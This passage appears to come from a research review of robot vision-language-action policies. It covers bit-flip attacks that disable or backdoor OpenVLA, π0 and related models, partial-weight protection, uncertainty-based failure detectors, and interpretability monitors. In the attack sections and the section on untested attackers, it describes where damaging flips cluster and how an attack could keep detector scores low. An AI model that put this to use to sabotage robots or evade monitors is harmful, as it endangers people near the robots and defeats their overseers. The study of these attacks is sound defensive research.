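The table gives closed-loop success rates on LIBERO. Each test with chosen flips used 30 runs, except OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, which used 50.

| Policy and suite | No flips | Chosen flips | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 88.0% | 0% after 3 | 80.0% after 300 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 80.0% | 0% after 5 | Not tested |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 83.3% | 0% after 2 | Not tested |
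| OpenVLA, Long | 50.0% | 0% after 1 | Not tested |
| π0, Spatial | 70.0% | 0% after about 100 | Near normal after 300 |
| π0, Object | 86.7% | 3.3% after 100 | 70.0% after 100 |
| π0.5, Spatial | 93.3% | 0% after 300 | 96.7% after 300 |

The evidence for OpenVLA-OFT is thinner. Gao and colleagues write that one flip in its action head was enough to make its tasks fail, but they give no success rate or number of runs. They report that three flips moved its actions by 0.828, slightly more than the size of a typical action.

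These budgets are approximate. In a separate set of runs, π0 still completed 2 of 30 tasks after 100 flips in the same direction. OpenVLA's success averaged 90.0% over five sets of 300 random flips, but five sets could easily miss a rare set that causes severe damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports severe damage in 26 of 500 random trials on a small 8-bit language model, although each of those trials flipped far more than 300 bits.

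An attacker can also flip bits to cause a specific error. Flipping three bits in OpenVLA reversed the gripper command on 99% of recorded steps while barely changing the arm's motion. A robot with this fault might move normally and then drop what it was carrying, though Gao and colleagues did not test this in full task runs.

### How small errors add up

Flipping three weight bits shifted OpenVLA's commands by an average of 0.105 per step. That is 62% of the size of the policy's typical action, 0.169, though Gao and colleagues call the shift modest. The damaged weights affect all of the roughly 200 steps in a task.

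If each step adds an error of size $e$ in the same direction, the total after $T$ steps is $Te$. If the directions are random, the typical total is only $\sqrt{T}\,e$. Over 200 steps, errors of 1 mm would add up to 20 cm in the first case and about 1.4 cm in the second. The search selects bits that push the action the same way across all the recorded observations, so the resulting errors tend to add up.

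An undamaged policy would correct the arm's drift, but here the correction depends on the same damaged weights. The drift can also take the arm into positions that the training demonstrations never covered. OpenVLA's failure after a single bit flip on the Long suite, which has the longest tasks, fits this explanation. However, OpenVLA completed only half of those tasks when undamaged, so it had less margin for error to begin with.

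### Twenty trials on a real arm

Gao and colleagues also tested a π0.5 policy trained for a real six-jointed arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. A collaborator loaded weights edited to match the effect of 100 chosen bit flips. The robot failed all 20 trials. It succeeded in 14 of 20 with its original weights and in 16 of 20 with 100 random flips.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the random flips are an imperfect control because they were spread over the whole model and all eight bit positions, while 99 of the 100 chosen flips were in the layer that outputs the action and 96 changed the first bit of a weight. A fairer control would flip the first bits of random weights in the output layer, to show how much the gradient search adds once an attacker knows which layer to damage.

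### Does flow matching resist corruption?

The gap between the policies persisted when Gao and colleagues stored the weights in 4 bits. OpenVLA failed after two bit flips and π0 after about 100. Flow matching might explain the gap, since a head that refines its action in ten steps has a chance to correct an error along the way.

But the number of bit flips needed to make π0 fail depended heavily on the attack. An objective that made the actions as large as possible, in any direction, needed about 1,000 flips, while one that pushed them all in a fixed direction needed about 100. A third objective maximized the squared distance from the normal actions. Its gradient was zero at the start, and π0 still succeeded in 76.7% of runs after 1,000 flips. Had this been the only attack tested, π0 would have looked almost immune. Gao and colleagues also chose all of π0's flips at once, and recalculating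 the gradient after each flip might reduce the number needed further. Early patch attacks on π0 and π0-FAST similarly failed because they were poorly suited to the policy.

Three flips moved π0's actions by 0.363, or 57% of their typical size, which is close to the 62% for OpenVLA and doesn't suggest that denoising removes the damage. Yet π0 kept about half its normal success rate after 30 flips, so some of its tolerance may arise after the head has produced an action. For example, its wrist camera may help it recover, or the errors may affect commands that matter less to the task.

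Gao and colleagues did find some sign that denoising shrinks errors. When they changed the starting noise slightly, π0's final action changed by only 0.16 to 0.38 times as much, and π0.5's by 0.04 to 0.22 times. A corrupted weight is harder to recover from because it adds a new error at every denoising step. If nearby denoising paths converge at a steady rate $\mu$, a change in the starting noise shrinks to $e^{-\mu}$ of its size, while a constant error in the velocity shrinks to

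$$C = \frac{1-e^{-\mu}}{\mu}$$

of what it would otherwise add up to. For the strongest shrinkage they measured, 0.04, $\mu$ is about 3.2 and $C$ is about 0.30, so convergence would reduce the damage about threefold. That could still add many flips to the budget, because the first few do most of the harm. On OpenVLA-OFT, going from 3 to 100 flips raised the action error only from 0.83 to 1.13. Gao and colleagues did not verify that the paths converge in this way, and they say they have not identified a cause for the gap in budgets.

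Research on video generators also suggests that repeated steps can make a damaged weight more harmful. Coalson, Aahad and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* that corrupting a stored weight did 2.4 to 8.6 times as much harm as a single calculation error. They suggest this is partly because the model reuses the weight at every denoising step, though their weight faults flipped two bits and their calculation errors only one.

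The backbone may explain part of the gap. The most damaging flips in OpenVLA were in an early layer of its language model, and language models without an action head can be just as fragile. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an attack that reduced an 8-bit Llama 3 model's score from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that removing a handful of weights wrecked Llama 3, Mistral and three other models. A cruder search found no such weights in Gemma 2, a later relative of the language model inside PaliGemma. These language-model studies did not test the exact models used in the robot policies, so their results are only a hint.

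π0's separate action expert could matter too. In OpenVLA, every action passes through the whole language model, so damage to an early layer spreads through all the later ones. π0 generates its actions in the expert, which draws on the backbone's features, and the most damaging bit flips were mostly in the expert's last layer. A regression policy could also have a separate expert, so any benefit from this design would not come from flow matching.

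Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VLAQuantBench*, tested a milder kind of damage by rounding the policies' weights and internal signals more coarsely. OpenVLA-OFT was most vulnerable in the last layer of its action head. Rounding only that layer's 28,672 weights to 4 bits and its inputs to 8 bits cut success on the Spatial suite from 100% to 18%. π0.5's output layer tolerated even coarser rounding, with 97% success. It did just as well when the head took a single denoising step, so repeated denoising can't explain the tolerance. π0.5's output layer was also the main target of the attack on the real arm, so tolerating small rounding errors doesn't protect it from large errors chosen by an attacker.

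The two flow-matching policies also differed widely when all eligible layers and their inputs were rounded to 4 bits. π0.5 failed every run, while π0 succeeded in 31% to 74% of runs, depending on the suite. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found π0.5 harder to disable than π0.

Zhao and colleagues provide further evidence against a general advantage for flow matching. They used 68 flips to plant a backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT and in GR00T N1.7, which has a flow-matching head. When a red mug was in view, success on the Spatial suite fell from 97.2% to 9.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 95.0% to 7.5% for GR00T. Both policies worked normally without the mug. The flips were in layers that carry visual features toward the part of the model that generates actions, so the attack did not have to alter the head. Zhao and colleagues set the number of flips in advance and used 16-bit weights, so their result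 does not show that the two policies require the same minimum number of flips.

A fair test would apply Gao and colleagues' search to policies that share a backbone and training data. The two versions of A1, one with a regression head and one with a flow-matching head, would be good candidates.

### Protecting part of the weights

Because the damaging bits cluster in a few layers, a defender might protect only those. Gao and colleagues tested this by removing the protected weights from the attacker's options and running the search again. These are the results for OpenVLA, which succeeded in 90% of runs without flips:

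| Protected weights | Success after 3 flips | After 10 flips | After 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| One early layer (3.1% of weights) | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Random selection (3.0% of weights) | 10% | Not tested | Not tested |

On OpenVLA-OFT, protecting only the action head didn't change the number of bit flips needed, because the attack flipped bits in the early language-model layer instead. Protecting both, which together make up 5.3% of the weights, raised the number needed from 3 to 100. Gao and colleagues based these counts on the size of the action error, so they don't show how many tasks the robot would complete.

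The approach failed on π0. Even with 14% of the expert's weights protected, the attack found enough damaging bits elsewhere. π0 takes more bit flips to disable, but its vulnerable bits are harder to protect.

All these tests assume that the protection is perfect and that the attacker can reach only the 8-bit weights. A policy also stores scale factors and other values at higher precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that, in six small image networks, a flip in a typical set of bias values did 65 to 12,000 times as much damage as one in a typical set of quantized weights. Damage was measured as the squared change in the network's output scores. An attacker who could reach such values in a robot policy might need fewer flips, and a defense that covers only the weights would leave those values unprotected.

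Protecting the whole model avoids guessing where an attack will land. Gao and colleagues estimate that basic check data for a 7-billion-parameter policy would take up about 0.9 GB and add verification time. *SANAI* (2026) embeds the check data in the weights. On a small language model, it detected and exactly reversed attacks of 1 to 100 bit flips in all 20 trials.

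## Estimating uncertainty and predicting failure

Error checks can reveal damaged weights, but an intact policy can also fail, often because the scene differs too much from its training data. The robot may keep moving smoothly while the policy fails. The action head affects what warning an overseer can get and how much extra computation the warning takes.

### What each head offers

*SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study of failure detection in VLAs, derives four uncertainty scores from a token head's probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the token chosen at position $i$, and let $H_i$ be the entropy of the full distribution at that position, which measures how evenly the head spreads its probability. For an action of $m$ tokens, the scores are

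$$\max_i(-\log p_i), \qquad -\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log p_i, \qquad \max_i H_i, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_i H_i$$

Suppose OpenVLA assigns probability 0.9 to six of the seven tokens it selects and 0.5 to the seventh, the gripper token. With natural logarithms, the maximum negative log-probability is 0.69 and the average is 0.19. Averaging therefore makes a single uncertain command much harder to detect than taking the maximum does.

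With a diffusion or flow-matching head, an observer can sample several action chunks for the same observation and measure how much they differ. A common measure is total variance, the sum of the variances of all the commands. Sampling also works with a token head.

A regression head outputs neither probabilities nor a spread of actions, so developers have to estimate its uncertainty in another way. They can train several policies and compare their actions, train an extra output to predict the size of the policy's errors, or use a probe, which is a small network trained to predict a property from the policy's internal activations.

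### Several valid actions

High uncertainty doesn't always predict failure. In the obstacle example, a token head that splits its probability evenly between the two routes, -0.4 and +0.4, has one bit of entropy. Samples from a flow-matching head with the same even split have a variance of 0.16, or a standard deviation of 0.4 on a scale from -1 to 1. Both scores are high, although either route is safe. Uncertainty can also be low when the policy is likely to fail. If the token head gave a probability of 0.99 to a command that hits the obstacle and 0.01 to another, its entropy would be only 0.08 bits.

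Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from several valid answers, and more training data doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data and is usually the better reason to stop a robot or call for help, but entropy and sample spread measure both kinds together.

### Failure detection on three policies

Gu and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Long suite, with 50 runs per task. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of runs, π0-FAST in 60.2% and π0 in 85.2%. They also tested a reproduction of π0 in another simulator, SimplerEnv, and π0-FAST on a real Franka arm. On the arm, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. In every setup, they held back some tasks to test whether a failure detector would work on tasks it had not been trained on.

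SAFE introduces a detector of the same name, a probe that reads the policy's last-layer features just before the policy converts them into token scores or a velocity. One version scores each step between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. The other uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Both train on runs labeled only as successes or failures.

The comparison included the token scores, the spread of ten samples, and STAC, which measures how well consecutive chunks agree where they overlap in time. A simpler feature-based method measured whether the current features were closer to those stored from successful or failed runs.

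In LIBERO, a successful run ends early and a failed one lasts until the time limit, so a detector could score perfectly just by counting steps. Gu and colleagues prevented this by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve on held-out tasks. This is the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so 50% is chance.

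| Detector | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum negative log-probability | 53.8% | 69.4% | Not applicable |
| Average token entropy | 50.0% | 58.6% | Not applicable |
| Total variance of ten samples | 65.4% | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| STAC with ten samples | Not applicable | 85.3% | 47.9% |
| Distance to stored features (cosine) | 69.5% | 84.6% | 70.3% |
| SAFE, summed scores | 73.5% | 80.4% | 73.3% |
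| SAFE, LSTM | 72.5% | 84.5% | 71.1% |

Token probabilities were the weakest option on both token heads. On the tasks used for training, OpenVLA's average negative log-probability scored 44.1%, which means that token probabilities tended to be slightly higher in failed runs than in successful ones. OpenVLA often failed by freezing or shaking in place, and a stuck policy may assign a high probability to staying where it is.

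The total variance is less informative about the arm's path than its name suggests. On all three policies, the variance of the gripper command alone did about as well as the total. Gripper commands tend to jump between open and closed, so their variance probably dominates the total, and the score mostly reflects whether the samples agree on closing the gripper.

Drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while the SAFE probe added less than a millisecond. The probe did worse on the real arm, where its summed version scored 86.8% on the tasks it had trained on and 64.2% on new ones. That was still the best result on new tasks, where the token scores ranged from 46% to 54%.

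### Does the ranking change with the head?

Internal features detected failures well on all three policies, so a probe on them is a reasonable default for any action head. The sampling methods were less consistent. STAC was the best detector for π0-FAST but slightly worse than chance for π0. The score for the variance of the gripper's movement through space fell similarly, from 80.0% for π0-FAST to 54.7% for π0.

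π0 and π0-FAST share a backbone design, so the head may explain part of this. But π0 also failed much less often, and the main failure on π0-FAST was unstable commands that swung the arm out of the camera's view. Chunks that change wildly from one moment to the next are easy for STAC to detect. OpenVLA differs from both in its backbone and training data, and STAC can't run on it at all because it predicts one action at a time.

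The estimates are also imprecise. Each simulated result is an average over three random choices of held-out tasks, and on π0 the standard deviation was 21 percentage points for STAC and 12 for SAFE's summed version. Differences of a few points between the leading detectors are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Turning a score into an alarm

A detector also needs a threshold. Gu and colleagues set theirs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past runs to limit the rate of false alarms. From a set of successful runs, they calculated a typical score $\mu_t$ and a margin $h_t$ for each time step. The alarm sounds when

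$$s_t > \mu_t + h_t$$

where $s_t$ is the current failure score. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run should stay below the line from start to finish with probability $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, at most one successful run in ten should set off a false alarm.

This guarantee doesn't limit the number of missed failures. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold for a new task. On held-out tasks, false alarms exceeded the intended rate in three of the five setups.

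Annotators marked the moment in each failed run when they would have stepped in, and the probe often raised an alarm earlier. On π0-FAST in simulation, with $\alpha$ at 0.15, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the probe was probably responding to tasks or starting positions that the policy handles badly.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) found that common evaluations on the Long suite mostly reward an uncertainty score for telling well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones. They are a weak test of whether the score can rank different runs of the same task. Telling tasks apart helps an operator decide which jobs to give a robot, but deciding when to stop a run already under way requires ranking runs of the same task.

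### Calibration of token confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if the robot succeeds in 80% of the runs for which the score is 80%. A calibrated score doesn't necessarily rank successful runs above failed ones. OpenVLA succeeds in 53.7% of runs on the Long suite, so a score of 53.7% before every run would be perfectly calibrated there but wouldn't help predict which runs would fail.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured calibration in OpenVLA and three other token policies, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. They took the average probability of the chosen tokens before the robot first moved and compared it with the outcome of the run. Each of the four LIBERO suites contributed 500 runs per policy. Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts the runs by confidence into $M$ groups and averages the gap between confidence and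 success:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g=1}^{M} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\lvert \text{success}_g - \text{confidence}_g \rvert$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of runs in group $g$ and $N$ is the total number of runs. If a group has an average confidence of 0.9 and a success rate of 0.7, its gap is 0.2.

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the suites where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA, which use learned or compressed action codes, showed no clear pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the probability a model assigns to a compressed code may be less closely tied to task success, though the four models also differ in other ways.

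The tokenizer also changes the scale of the scores. In *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026), the choice of tokenizer alone shifted token entropy by 0.75 bits per position, so a threshold that works for one token head won't necessarily work for another. This matters because some researchers already use token entropy to decide when a human should intervene, as *AWARE* (2026) notes.

OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then leveled off or got worse. Token probabilities describe the next movement, so they can stay high after the robot has made success impossible, for example by knocking over the bottle it was meant to move. Averaging confidence over all the steps so far separated successes from failures better, but the averages were far too high for failed runs.

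Zollo and Zemel tried two ways to improve calibration. One rewords the instruction 20 times and averages the confidence scores, while the robot still acts on the original wording. This reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%, with smaller gains on the other models. The other corrects the confidence of each command dimension separately, because a single correction may not suit both a gripper command, which appears in nearly every demonstration, and a large wrist rotation, which may be rare.

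### The bend in a denoising path

Sampling a flow-matching head many times is slow, so several groups in 2026 looked for uncertainty inside a single denoising pass. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, measured how much the path bends. An ideal path is straight if only one action fits the scene and bends if several do. With $v_t$ as the velocity at step $t$ of $T$, their score is

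$$\text{accel} = \frac{T\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert v_t - v_{t-1}\rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

When 0.30 is the only correct command, the velocity never changes and the score is 0. In the obstacle example, a path that starts at 0.90 has a velocity of -0.90 at first and about +0.26 at the end, which gives a score of about 1.9. Both routes are safe, so a high score again doesn't necessarily mean the policy will fail. A score of 0 doesn't rule out failure either, because a policy that heads straight for a wrong action also scores 0.

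Rao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a trained π0.5 policy that had to steer around six obstacles. The score was high where the resampled paths split into different routes.

The calculation uses velocities that the head has already computed, so it needs no extra passes through the network. Across 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, the rank correlation between its result and the spread of resampled chunks ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. Using only the early part of the path often raised the correlation.

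The failure-detection tests covered four flow-matching policies on LIBERO and on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, and one policy on a real two-armed robot. All thresholds were set to target false alarms in 10% of successful runs. On average, the bend detected 69% of failures. ACE, which measures the entropy of resampled chunks, detected 58% and STAC 57%, although both used 32 samples per decision in simulation and 16 on the real robot.

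SAFE averaged 64% after training on only 32 labeled runs in simulation and six on the real robot. On π0.5 in the kitchen, it still found 83% of failures, compared with 49% for the bend. The bend is therefore attractive when labeled failures are scarce, but it doesn't replace a well-trained probe.

Rao and colleagues also changed how the alarm works. Successful runs end early, so a threshold that varies with time has little calibration data for the later stages of a long run. Their alarm instead accumulates any excess over the normal score:

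$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \mu_0 - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the current score, $\mu_0$ is its normal level and $k$ is an allowance for brief spikes. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ passes a fixed limit, which is calibrated on the peak value of $S_t$ in each successful run. With 50 such runs and a 10% false-alarm target, the standard conformal rule sets the limit at the 46th-smallest peak.

The method missed failures in which the policy was confidently wrong. In one run, the robot turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one, and the score stayed low. It also missed small errors in precise tasks, such as pressing a microwave button. Many alarms in successful runs came when the robot fumbled and then recovered, which an overseer might still want to know about.

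The score can also be computed for each arm. When an operator covered the left wrist camera of the two-armed robot, the left arm's alarm sounded after 1.2 seconds and the right arm's after 16.5 seconds.

### Disagreement between two policies

Comparing separately trained policies can help distinguish a lack of knowledge from a choice between valid actions. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned the same base policy twice, with the data in a different order each time, and compared the two velocity fields along a denoising path. For policies 1 and 2, the disagreement over $N$ steps is

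$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1} \frac{\tau_\ell}{1-\tau_\ell}\,\lVert v_1(A^{\tau_\ell}) - v_2(A^{\tau_\ell})\rVert^2$$

They average this over several noise samples and over paths generated by each policy. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It weights differences by 0 at the start of the path, 1 halfway and 9 at flow time 0.9, so late differences count most.

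In the obstacle example, two perfectly trained policies have the same velocity field, so their disagreement is zero, even though samples from either policy go around the obstacle both ways. In an unfamiliar scene the training data don't determine the velocity, so the two policies are more likely to differ.

The disagreement-based method reached an average balanced accuracy of 72% across a simple pushing task, LIBERO-Plus and a real robot, compared with 61% for ACE. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. The method also produced fewer false alarms than two methods that look for unfamiliar images, raising no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54%. A capable policy can often complete its task with a new object on the table, so novelty alone is a poor reason to stop it.

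The drawback is the need to train and run more than one policy. Römer and colleagues measured how much accuracy they lost on the real robot when they reduced the computation:

| Setup | Balanced accuracy | Added time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Four policies | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two policies | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two policies, one flow time, one sample | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy and a copy with noise added to its weights | 68% | 29 ms |

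The last version needs no second round of training and still outperformed ACE and STAC by 14 to 25 points on the same robot.

The scores also differed in how well they predicted which tasks would be difficult for a policy. On SmolVLA, the rank correlation with task failure was 0.71 for disagreement, 0.31 for ACE and 0.10 for the entropy of the backbone's language tokens. The low correlation for token entropy is unsurprising, because those tokens don't drive the arm.

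Keller and colleagues replaced the second policy with a measure of how far an observation lies from the training data. They store the policy's features $Z$ for observations from the demonstrations. For new features $z$, they compute

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

where $k$ measures similarity from 0 to 1, $K_{ZZ}$ holds the similarities among the stored observations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The result is close to 0 near the stored data and close to 1 far from it. With a single stored observation and a similarity of 0.5, it is about 0.75.

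On SmolVLA, this novelty measure did about as well as a two-policy ensemble at ranking tasks and choosing new demonstrations, and it scored observations up to 50 times faster. One version uses only the backbone's features, so it should also work with a regression head, although Keller and colleagues tested only a flow-matching policy. Separate scores for the cameras, the instruction and the joint readings can show which input is unfamiliar. Like other novelty measures, it detects unfamiliar inputs, which don't necessarily lead to failure.

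### A variance learned during training

A policy can also learn to predict the size of its own errors. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, added this to a flow-matching head. Alongside each velocity $v$, the head outputs the logarithm $\rho$ of an expected squared error. With $u$ as the correct velocity, the loss for each command is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\rho}(v-u)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho$$

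The first term penalizes an error more heavily if the head predicted a small error. The second term stops the head from predicting large errors everywhere. If the squared error is typically 0.04, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance $e^{\rho}$ is also 0.04.

A regression head could use the same loss on its commands. In the obstacle example, it would output a command of 0 with a variance of 0.16. An observer could tell from the variance that something was unclear, but the command would still send the arm into the obstacle. *SURE* (2026) takes a related approach on OpenVLA's backbone, with an action decoder that represents uncertainty in the gripper's translation and rotation.

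LM-X carries the predicted variance through the denoising steps to estimate the variance of the final action. The variance output shares almost all of its network with the velocity output, but carrying the variance through requires additional derivatives at every step, and the policy has to train with the new loss. In a small controlled study on five simulated tasks, average success was 65.2% with the variance output and 63.6% without it, so adding it didn't appear to harm control.

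On seven real tasks, Lou and colleagues tested whether the variance could identify the chunks with the largest errors (roughly the worst tenth). The average precision was 0.59, compared with about 0.10 for guessing. An alarm based on sudden rises in the variance came 1.54 seconds before failure on average, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Without large-scale pretraining, the same architecture had an average precision of 0.49, and its alarm came 0.93 seconds before failure on average.

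These comparisons measure the benefit of pretraining. They don't include resampling, so it is unclear whether the learned variance is better than drawing several chunks. Lou and colleagues also caution that the learned variance doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

### Deciding how much of a chunk to execute

An uncertainty score can trigger an alarm or determine how many actions the robot carries out before it takes a new observation. Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC) draws 20 action chunks and replans at the point where their entropy rises most sharply. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer et al., 2026) replaces the 20 chunks with a calculation on a single chunk.

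Their method, DUAC, measures whether nearby denoising paths are converging. For action $i$ in the chunk, with $D$ command dimensions, it computes

$$U_i(\tau) = \frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau}\left[D + (1-\tau)\,\text{Tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial A_i^{\tau}}\right)\right]$$

The trace sums how strongly each command's velocity responds to a change in that command. For an ideal velocity field, $U_i$ is the variance remaining in the final action given the current point on the path. LM-X instead learns a variance at each denoising step, which equals $U_i$ divided by $(1-\tau)^2$.

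For the obstacle path that starts at 0.90, the remaining variance is about 0.14 halfway through and nearly zero at flow time 0.9, where DUAC takes its measurement. By then, the path leads to only one side of the obstacle. Independent samples would still have a variance of 0.16 because they would include both routes.

DUAC then finds where the running average of the scores rises most. If the first four actions score 1, 1, 1 and 5 and the later scores cause no sharper rise, the robot executes three actions, or a set minimum if that is higher, and then looks again. This rule depends on changes within the chunk, so it wouldn't stop a robot whose actions were all equally uncertain.

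On a version of LIBERO with moved objects, π0.5 took 68 milliseconds to generate a chunk with no uncertainty estimate and had a success rate of 47.2%. With DUAC it took 204 milliseconds and succeeded 49.2% of the time, and with AAC it took 583 milliseconds and succeeded 48.7% of the time. In the RoboCasa kitchen, DUAC reached 52.3% and AAC 47.1%, but always executing 25 actions gave 51.8%. DUAC is clearly faster than AAC, but its success rate is only slightly higher than that of a well-chosen fixed length.

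The clearest difference appeared in tasks with several valid strategies. When the robot had to put two moka pots on a stove, it could start with either. DUAC and AAC both succeeded in 75% of runs, but DUAC replanned about 15% less often. When the robot had to open a double door, DUAC succeeded in 62% of runs and AAC in 36%. Frequent replanning gives a policy more chances to switch strategies midway, which may explain the gap. However, DUAC's advantage in closing a double door was only two points, so having several valid strategies can't be the whole explanation.

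### Untested against attackers

None of these experiments included an optimized attack. The failures came from ordinary mistakes, moved objects, new camera angles, reworded instructions, clutter, or covered cameras. An attacker may produce failures that look quite different.

A targeted attack on a token head, such as TMA, reduces the negative log-probability of the attacker's chosen token. Token scores use this same quantity as a sign of uncertainty, so the policy appears more confident the better the attack works. On a flow-matching head, an attack that moves every velocity toward one harmful action could produce a straight path and tightly grouped samples. Flipped weight bits that push all actions the same way could leave the spread between samples unchanged.

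Disagreement between policies may be harder to evade, since DRIFT's patches transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5. But Römer and colleagues fine-tuned their policies from one base model on the same data, so one patch might fool both. An attacker with the weights could also add a detector's score to the attack's objective. When Wang, Xu and Li tried this against their own check on the arm's position, the patches that escaped detection did little damage. A comparable test of uncertainty scores would apply DRIFT to π0, record each score, and then redesign the patch to keep the scores low.

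## Reading what a policy is about to do from its internals

An uncertainty score can indicate that a run may fail, but not which object the arm is about to grasp or which way it will move. A monitor can look for that information in the policy's activations, or in any text the policy writes before it acts.

The information a monitor finds may be readable, decodable or causal, and none of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose the task is to turn on a stove. If the policy writes "turn the knob on the stove", the information is readable. If a probe can recover "stove" from the activations, it is decodable. It is causal only if changing it changes where the arm goes. A monitor that relies on text or activations that don't affect the action could report "stove" while the arm reaches for something else.

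### Neurons that correspond to words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for recognizable concepts inside two policies with token heads, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. Both are transformers, and each transformer layer contains a feedforward block whose output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The activation $f_i(x)$ depends on the input, while the value vector $w_i$ stays fixed after training. It has the same length as the output layer's input, so the output layer can convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the vector represents. For one vector in π0-FAST, they include "slow", "slowest" and "calm". For one in OpenVLA, they include "up" and the action token for 0.428.

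To check whether robot training had destroyed this structure, the team sampled ten value vectors from each layer of PaliGemma and of the robot policy built on it. They counted a vector as interpretable if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. The share of interpretable vectors was similar in both models, although the robot policy outputs only action tokens.

They then tested whether these concepts can change the motion. They chose groups of neurons by their tokens and fixed their activations at a constant value while the policy ran. If a neuron's activation is normally 0.4 and the constant is 10, the block's output shifts by 9.6 times that neuron's value vector.

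On LIBERO's Long suite, activating "fast" neurons in OpenVLA moved the gripper 28% farther on average than activating "slow" neurons, though the difference ranged from negligible to 149% across settings. Activating "up" neurons from the second half of the network produced an average displacement of 0.086, compared with 0.007 for those from the first half.

For a test on a real UR5 arm, the team fine-tuned π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning either in the instruction. Steering six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths when the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket. In a second task, steering six neurons for "slow" and "safe" produced the slowest commands. Steering random neurons had little effect, and adding the words to the instruction had less effect than steering did. However, steering the "high" and "fast" neurons left the motion close to normal.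 The speed result also comes from commands the robot never executed, because the team computed every variant's action at each step but ran only the unsteered one.

These experiments show that forcing the neurons' activations to a set value can change the robot's motion. They don't establish that the same neurons control speed in ordinary operation, or that a monitor could predict speed by reading them. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which an overseer would want to tell apart.

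### Why an action expert has no words to read

Vocabulary projection works on a token head because words and action tokens share one output layer. The action expert in π0 or π0.5 has no layer that it shares with words. Its features have half as many dimensions as the backbone's, so the backbone's output layer can't be applied to them. The expert's own output layer produces a velocity, with one number per command and no entry for "slow" or "stove". An engineer could project the expert's value vectors onto that layer and learn that one of them pushes the gripper upwards. But this would only describe a coordinate at a single denoising step, and wouldn't identify the object or the goal.

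The backbone of such a policy still has a vocabulary, so its neurons can be projected onto words. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) did this for π0.5. The share of neurons associated with motion verbs such as "pick" and "push" rose from 26% in the first layer to 40% in the last, and the share associated with the gripper rose from 6% to 18%. But these neurons affect the arm only through the expert, so reading them leaves the last part of the computation unmonitored.

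A regression head like OpenVLA-OFT's is an intermediate case. It has no action tokens, but it is a small network on top of a complete language model, so projection can still be applied to most of the computation from image to motion.

### Sparse features

Grant and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which need no vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of features:

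$$z = \text{TopK}(W(h-b)), \qquad \hat h = W^{\top} z + b$$

TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary for π0.5's expert has 8,192 features for an activation of 1,024 numbers. The team labeled a feature by comparing how active it was in tasks with and without a concept, such as a particular object or motion. They trained more than 520 autoencoders on five VLAs and found features for 79 concepts.

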